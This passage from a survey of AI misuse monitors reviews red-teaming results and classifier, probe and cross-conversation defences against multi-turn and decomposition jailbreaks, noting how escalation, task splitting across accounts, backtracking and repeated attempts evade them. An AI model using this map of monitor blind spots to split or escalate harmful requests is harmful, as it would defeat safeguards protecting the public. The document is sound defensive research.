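Gradual escalation may be a weak point of this design. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model's activations for a harmful reply usually looked more harmless when more of a Crescendo dialogue came before it. Their classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so Anthropic's probe may not have the same problem. If it does, the second stage can't catch the attacks the probe misses, because it reads only what the probe flags.

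### The red-teaming results

Anthropic offered outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to find universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most questions in a domain. The eight test questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models scored the answers using a checklist, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability.

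| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
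| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the final system. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

The compute savings are clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the earlier pair, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Together, the three systems that read the exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier pair. This is better evidence that context helps, although the campaigns differed in target models,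 questions and rewards.

The results are limited evidence about multi-turn attacks, because red-teamers could use any technique and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many attempts escalated over several turns. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound.

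The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the improvement over that version is modest. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. These rates count all refused queries, including any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate may be a little lower.

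### How false alarms add up

A low false-alarm rate per message can become a much higher rate per conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages and a conversation has 20 turns. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999^20 = 1.98%

About one honest conversation in 50 would be interrupted. At 0.05% per message, the share would be about 1%.

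The errors are probably not independent. A chemistry teacher may set off the same filter repeatedly, while someone asking for recipes never does. Such correlation lowers the share of honest conversations that the filter interrupts but concentrates the interruptions on fewer people. In the extreme case, where the filter flags either every message in a conversation or none, it interrupts only 0.1% of honest conversations.

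Flagging even 2% of honest conversations is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack (an invented figure) and the filter catches 95% of attacks. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 attacks and flag about 19,800 honest conversations, so only about one flagged conversation in 210 would be an attack. If the filter instead judged each conversation once, with a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 1,000 honest conversations, and about one flagged conversation in 12 would be an attack.

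But a single judgement at the end comes too late to stop an attack. To intervene in time, a monitor must judge the conversation again at every turn, which brings back the 20 opportunities for error. Each judgement covers all the earlier text, so the same mistakes should tend to recur, and the share of honest conversations wrongly flagged would probably fall between 0.1% and 2%. A developer can control this share directly by taking the highest score in each of many honest conversations and setting the threshold so that only 0.1% of those scores exceed it.

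Context can also prevent false alarms. Ma and colleagues found that most of their system's false alarms came from the part that scores the current message, which reacted to words such as "kill" in "kill the process". A simple keyword filter would flag that phrase, even though it is ordinary after ten messages about a computer fault.

### A single-prompt detector in dialogue

More context doesn't help every detector. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted GradSafe, which detects unsafe prompts from a model's gradients. A gradient shows how changes to the model's weights would affect its output. GradSafe pairs a prompt x with the compliant opening "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the score is the cosine between the new gradient and an average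 unsafe one:

S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g_unsafe)

Sheta and colleagues applied this to windows of consecutive user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring window. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 when separating the human-written MHJ attack dialogues from 183 honest chats written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.76 when separating them from 2,000 real conversations in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of the real ones, which would make the detector unusable.

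Classifying single messages worked better than classifying longer windows on the real conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, where harmless text in the window obscures the harmful part. Taking the highest score also gives longer conversations more chances to trigger a false alarm, and the researchers recommend thresholds that depend on length.

On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUROC for single messages was 0.50, and with longer windows the detector ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations. Like Hu and colleagues' steering filter, the detector reads only the user's messages, so it misses the harmful content that Crescendo builds up in the target's replies. The gradient detector's scores were also nearly random on another target, Qwen2.5-7B.

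### Scoring risk without training

Ma and colleagues' system, THRD, uses language models with written instructions to track risk through a conversation, with no additional training. At turn i, one part grades the current message from 1 to 5, giving R_i. Another judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and a third judges whether the model's reply could help someone cause harm. The system combines the current grade with the other two judgements from the previous turn:

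F_i = R_i + (1 − (R_i − 1)/4) · √(αJ_h² + βJ_r²)

J_h is zero if the history was judged safe and a fixed positive number otherwise, and J_r is set the same way for the last reply. α and β set their relative importance. The history counts fully when the current message looks harmless (R_i = 1), counts for half at R_i = 3, and is ignored at R_i = 5, when the message is alarming enough by itself. The score gets an extra penalty if it has not fallen over three consecutive turns. Depending on the total, the model answers normally, answers cautiously or refuses.

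THRD reduced the success rates of X-Teaming and Tempest from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0% on two small open-weight models. Two defences designed for single prompts, applied separately at each turn, cut Tempest's success rate to below 7%, but X-Teaming still succeeded 17–86% of the time. This supports the idea that only some multi-turn attacks can be detected from individual messages.

THRD raised the false refusal rate on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points on each model, from 9.6% to 12.4% on one and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. But XSTest contains only single prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of THRD's rule of refusing every message in a conversation after its first refusal. A false refusal at turn 3 of a 20-turn conversation would therefore also deny an honest user answers to the remaining 17 messages.

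The rule is also easy to evade if the attacker controls the conversation history. After backtracking or a restart, a monitor without its own record would miss the earlier refusal. THRD checks each reply only after the user has received it, so the check can raise the risk score for the next turn but can't withhold the reply that completes an attack.

### The shape of a conversation

PsychoPass, the method in Ozmen and Majumdar's study, examines how a conversation changes from message to message, without judging whether any message is harmful. It converts each message into a list of numbers representing its wording or meaning, so the conversation becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. It then measures features of the path, such as its length, how direct it is and whether it returns to earlier subjects.

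These features predicted which Crescendo attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.991. Nearly all of this predictive power came from conversation length, because successful attacks stopped early and failed ones continued to the eight-turn limit. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of the longer conversations, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The features still had some predictive power after only two turns, when a content-based safety classifier did no better than chance.

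PsychoPass offers an interesting finding about attacks, but it is not yet a usable monitor. About 70% of the attacks it predicted would succeed in the six-turn test actually failed. More importantly, it compared successful attacks with failed ones, so the results don't show whether it can distinguish an attacker from an honest user.

### Learning when to block

TurnGate, the monitor in *One Turn Too Late*, reads the dialogue and the model's planned reply, then passes or blocks the reply before the user sees it. Its training depends on a precise definition of the right moment to block:

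t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here x_t is the dialogue including the planned reply, and g is the attacker's objective. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could now achieve g with the information in the dialogue. If the dialogue never reaches that point, t* is infinite. The same questions can give different values of t*, depending on how much the model reveals in its answers.

The researchers generated 8,000 attack dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, marked t* in each, and paired them with 8,000 honest dialogues that use similar technical language. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning to reward well-timed blocks and penalise early, late and mistaken ones. Wei and colleagues later found that rewarding each decision only for its own turn worked almost as well after they recalibrated the threshold.

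| Monitor | Honest dialogues passed | Harmful dialogues missed | Harmful dialogues blocked early | Harmful dialogues blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on one label per dialogue | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

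The monitor trained on whole-dialogue labels missed the fewest attacks, but it blocked nearly two-thirds of them too early and also blocked two-fifths of the honest dialogues. It had learned which dialogues were harmful but not when they became so. TurnGate struck a better balance, though it still blocked 16.6% of honest dialogues. That rate would presumably be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the honest dialogues to resemble the attacks.

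In live tests, an attacker that could revise its questions and backtrack succeeded 26% of the time with the smallest budget, five attempts, and just under 68% of the time with five times that budget. TurnGate also did worse on unfamiliar subjects. When trained on chemistry and tested on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of harmful dialogues, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity.

A simple cost comparison helps explain where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that the planned reply would complete a harmful task. Blocking is worthwhile if the expected harm of passing the reply exceeds the expected cost of blocking an honest user:

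p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false, or p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If letting through weapon instructions is 999 times as bad as one mistaken refusal, the monitor should block when the probability of such instructions reaches 0.1%. If letting through a profane paragraph is no worse than a mistaken refusal, it should block only above 50%. A single threshold for every subject would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

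Before t*, letting a reply through does little harm by definition, so the monitor can wait for more evidence. This works less well if partial information is already valuable, or if the attacker can collect the missing pieces in other conversations. Judging planned replies can also cause delays. TurnGate judges a finished reply, so the user has to wait for the whole answer, whereas Anthropic's system can stop a reply while the model is writing it.

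The subjects a filter covers matter as well as its timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show how well the system would stop cyberattacks.

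## Monitors that link requests across conversations and accounts

A classifier that reads whole conversations still evaluates each one separately, so it can miss a harmful task that an attacker has split across several. The attacker combines the answers outside the service, where the provider can't see them.

To detect such an attack, a service has to keep some information from earlier requests and compare new requests with it. A running summary of a conversation takes few resources to maintain but covers only that conversation. An account's history covers all of one customer's conversations but nothing from other accounts. Grouping similar requests from all customers can link requests from different accounts, but it can also group unrelated, honest users who asked about the same subject.

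### Judging each request with the earlier ones

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple monitor for decomposition attacks. After each request, a language model reads the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. The monitor stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, a small model with a good prompt did this better than reasoning models and cost much less to run.

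The 2025 study also produced a dataset, DecomposedHarm, with 4,641 tasks. The part about AI agents has 582 harmful goals, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks structured the same way. Each harmful example marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

Pramod and colleagues reran the monitor's prompts in October 2026 on longer transcripts, in which an agent carries out the requests using simulated tools. With Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the simplest prompt caught 94% of the harmful ones. With the prompts that included worked examples, which had done well in 2025, the monitor gave its highest score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. Even a 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for a monitor that blocks conversations automatically,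 but it makes more sense for one that only sends flagged transcripts to a second, more careful check.

Mixing in unrelated requests had little effect on detection. When Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful steps, the share of attacks the monitor caught fell by one to five percentage points. The monitor still received every harmful request, which would not have been true if the attacker had split them across several conversations.

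The cost depends mainly on how often the monitor rereads the conversation. Rereading a 30-message transcript after every message means reading 465 messages in total instead of 30. Asking Qwen3.6 27B to reason step by step made its output 38 to 113 times as long and its scores slightly worse. Using a smaller model is a better way to save money, since a similar whole-conversation monitor still had an AUROC of 0.94 with a 2-billion-parameter model.

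Delay may be a bigger problem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tested a version that reads a fixed window of recent requests. Under load, the slowest 1% of its checks took nearly a second, and it wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. But they tested it on a mixed stream of requests from many users, and it was designed to follow one user.

### When a flag is timely

Most tests of monitors ask only whether the monitor flagged a harmful transcript. In DecomposedHarm, a flag on the very first request earns full credit, although at that point the user may have asked nothing unusual. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts also scores the timing. It defines a harm window:

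W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. O_exec is the first tool call once the agent has committed to the overall goal, and it normally carries out that goal. The monitor's first flag is timely if it falls between E and O_exec, inclusive. In one fictional example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 (E) and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68 (O_exec). A first flag from message 25 to message 68 is timely, one at message 14 is early, and one at message 71 is too late.

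The table gives results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The threshold can differ between the two columns, but in both the monitor flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind all the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% |
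| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model call extracts | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| The user's requests and tool results (simplest 2025 prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The window scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

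Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, partly because of how the window is defined. The monitor in the second row scores every message, so it often flags the user's request one message before the agent agrees to it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raises its window rate from 16.6% to 41.0%. Of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent, which a provider might well want to know about. The low scores therefore suggest that an automatic block would often interrupt an agent before it had done anything harmful, not that the monitors would let most attacks through.

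The monitors also flagged many of the benchmark's transcripts in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the intent of the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% of these transcripts on nearly every model tested, and those that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, since nothing harmful happened. That seems right if a flag blocks the conversation, but if it only adds a note to the customer's record, a refused request is useful evidence about what the customer wants.

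One model wrote all the agent messages and tool results in the benchmark, and the attackers don't react to the monitor, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work against a determined attacker.

### Grouping similar requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for attacks spread across several conversations. Their test attack used a weak open-weight model to coordinate several GPT-5.2 agents, each of which saw only a narrow piece of a hacking exercise. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught nearly all attacks carried out within one conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

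Their monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor scores the request and its conversation for suspiciousness.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest existing group or starts a new one.
3. The group keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request looks fairly suspicious, or the group has gathered enough weak evidence from several sessions, a language model reads the request beside the group's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it.

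Comparing a request with a limited number of groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request, and only a few requests reach step 4. For about 99% of traffic, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor.

The gain in detection was moderate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused at least one request in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so some of the attackers may still have got much of what they needed.

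These false-alarm rates are high for a live service, since a 1.5% rate flags about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues also found that the grouping monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months. They found that rewording could spread one attack across neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. The exercise also showed that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt. Comparing attempts this way might also expose multi-turn attacks that restart or run several branches.

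TwinGate uses no account data. It relies on a small model trained to place the fragments of one harmful task close together, even when their subjects have little in common, and to keep harmless requests away from them. The system blocks a request that falls too close to an earlier one. Before this check, a second, untrained model looks for near-duplicates of earlier requests and repeats the earlier decision if it finds one, so that a common harmless question isn't blocked merely because it recurs.

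In its designers' tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It typically intervened at the second or third fragment of a task, and 99% of its checks took under 0.3 seconds. It cut the success rate of an adaptive decomposition attack from about 99% to 9%, or to 18% when the attacker knew the model's weights.

In both studies, though, the harmless traffic was mostly ordinary chat, coding and web tasks. Neither study deliberately included honest users who wanted the same pieces of information as the attacker. A monitor could therefore do well partly by recognising the subject matter, without detecting whether anyone was assembling the pieces.

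### What the defender cannot see

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examines what any monitor could achieve in the harder case where the service can't attribute all of an attacker's requests to one user. Bowen Sun led both this study and the work on TwinGate.

The analysis groups requests in two ways. A *linkable group* contains requests that the service can tell belong together, for example through an account. An *access coalition* contains requests whose answers reach the same party. The two may not match, since one party can receive answers from several linkable groups.

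Sun and colleagues assume a defender that has the full history of requests, exact labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It may even know precisely what each request would provide, but it doesn't know who will combine the answers. Three strangers who each ask for one piece can therefore leave the same record as a single attacker who collects all three, and the defender must act the same way in both cases. Summaries, classifier scores and the model's own draft replies don't help, because the service computes them from the same record.

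The theorem gives the lowest attack success rate such a defender can reach:

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the expected number of honest requests the defender blocks. To find D, count the honest requests for the step of each harmful task that the fewest honest users request, then add the counts. Suppose a task needs two steps, and honest users make 10 requests for the first and 30 for the second. The defender can't tell the attacker's request from the others, so to stop the task while blocking as few honest requests as possible, it must block every request for the first step, including the 10 honest ones. If it does this half the time, it blocks 5 honest requests on average and leaves the attacker a 50% chance.

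The formula assumes that the attacker tries each step once and has only one route to the goal, that different tasks don't share steps, and that nothing in the record distinguishes the attacker's request from honest requests for the same thing.

The last assumption depends on how honest requests are grouped. If the people who need a capability return repeatedly in groups the service recognises, it can serve them and hold back requests from sources with no history. If honest requests also arrive without a recognisable history, the defender has no basis for separating them from the attacker's. In Sun and colleagues' data, the defender had to refuse about 0.8% of honest requests to reduce the attacker's success rate to zero in the first situation, and 17.5% in the second. If the defender can refuse at most 1% of honest requests, the formula gives the attacker a success rate of about 94% in the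 second situation.

Repeated attempts remove most of the advantage even in the first situation. The attacker's calculated success rate rises to 37% with two tries per step and to 92% with sixteen. The attacker sees which requests get through, but the defender never learns whether a refusal stopped an attack or inconvenienced an honest user.

### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested actual monitors on 91 synthetic programming tasks with harmful purposes, run only in a sandbox. Commercial models refused each task as a whole and a weak local model couldn't complete it alone, but a commercial model answered all the separate parts. The tasks needed 365 pieces of functionality. The researchers also generated 11,393 requests for the same pieces with harmless purposes and checked that the answers passed the same software tests.

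A monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows results when the attacker had one attempt at each step, first on task families from the main test and then on 11 families that the defences had never seen.

| Monitor | Attack success, main test | Matched honest requests refused | Attack success, new families | Matched honest requests refused |
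|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Groups of similar requests, modelled on Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary, modelled on the 2025 sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact record of every piece released to anyone | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No monitor stopped a useful share of attacks within both limits. The system in the last row is unrealistic because it uses the researchers' own list of what each request provides. It stops every attack, but only by treating all users as one person.

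The results for existing monitors are weaker evidence than the theorem. The matched requests all began with the same 162 characters of generated text, and four of the judges read only the first 400 characters, so they usually missed the actual request. The grouping monitor was also a reconstruction of Brown and colleagues' system. When Sun and colleagues removed the shared opening, most of the monitors could still recognise which capability a request asked for, but, as the theorem predicts, none did much better than chance at telling the attacker's requests from honest ones.

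The 1% limit is also open to question because it applies only to honest requests for the same capabilities. If one honest request in a thousand were of this kind (an invented figure), refusing 22% of them would add only about 0.02 percentage points to a service's overall refusal rate. A provider might accept that for the most dangerous tasks, but the refusals would fall almost entirely on a small group, such as security professionals, who would find the service unreliable for their work.

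### Identity checks, shared signals and limits on knowledge

Sun and colleagues conclude that a better defence needs either information from outside the record of requests or some control over how people use the answers. Identity checks are the most direct way to get that information. The theorem suggests that they needn't cover every request. If each dangerous task has one necessary step that few honest users ask for, a provider could require verification for that step alone. This works less well where every step is common, as in much ordinary programming. Verification also identifies the person asking but not who will receive the answer, and it shuts out people who can't prove a professional reason, such as independent researchers.

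For agents that act through tools, a provider can instead check what the customer has permission to do. For example, an agent might test a computer system's security only after the customer proves that they control the system. The provider then doesn't have to infer the customer's intentions from their questions, but this check offers no protection when the harmful result is information.

Sharing signals between providers can help when attackers use coding assistants from several companies, as in the Cisco Talos logs, because no company has the full record. Providers could fairly easily exchange details of accounts they have banned or campaigns they have identified. Detecting a new decomposition attack would be much harder. Its pieces look like ordinary requests, so providers would have to compare ordinary traffic. Sharing signals would not cover open-weight models that attackers run on their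 own machines.

Developers could also limit what a model knows, for example by leaving some material out of its training data. This protects against split questions without any monitoring, and repeated attempts don't help the attacker. But honest users lose the missing knowledge too, so this approach suits narrow subjects with few legitimate users. Removing general skills such as programming or chemistry would make the model much less useful, and an agent with web access may be able to look up what the model never learned.

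A provider can also link requests after responding to them, as Anthropic did when it connected evidence from separate sessions in the 2025 espionage campaign. Reviewers can then wait for stronger evidence than an automatic block allows, so they should make fewer mistakes, but the attacker already has some of the answers.

### The cost to privacy

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and linking requests across conversations and accounts extends that surveillance. A monitor that groups requests must store some data from each customer to assess the others, whereas a conversation that is filtered on its own can be deleted afterwards. In Brown and colleagues' design, a language model reads excerpts from several people's conversations together. Grouping requests can also bring an honest user under suspicion because of what strangers asked.

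A service can't connect a new request to one it has deleted, so how long it keeps data also limits which attacks it can detect. TwinGate stores numerical representations instead of the messages, but these still encode what people asked about. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor held about six million of these representations, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. TwinGate's designers consider indefinite storage impractical and a violation of privacy principles, so the system merges similar entries and discards old ones. Detection held up well when the system kept one entry for every four requests, but got much worse at one for every ten.

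A service could intrude less on users' privacy by keeping only suspicious requests, as Brown and colleagues' groups largely do. This works if some of the attacker's requests are suspicious. In a well-executed decomposition attack, each question is ordinary, so a service that wants to detect the attack has to keep everyone else's ordinary questions too.
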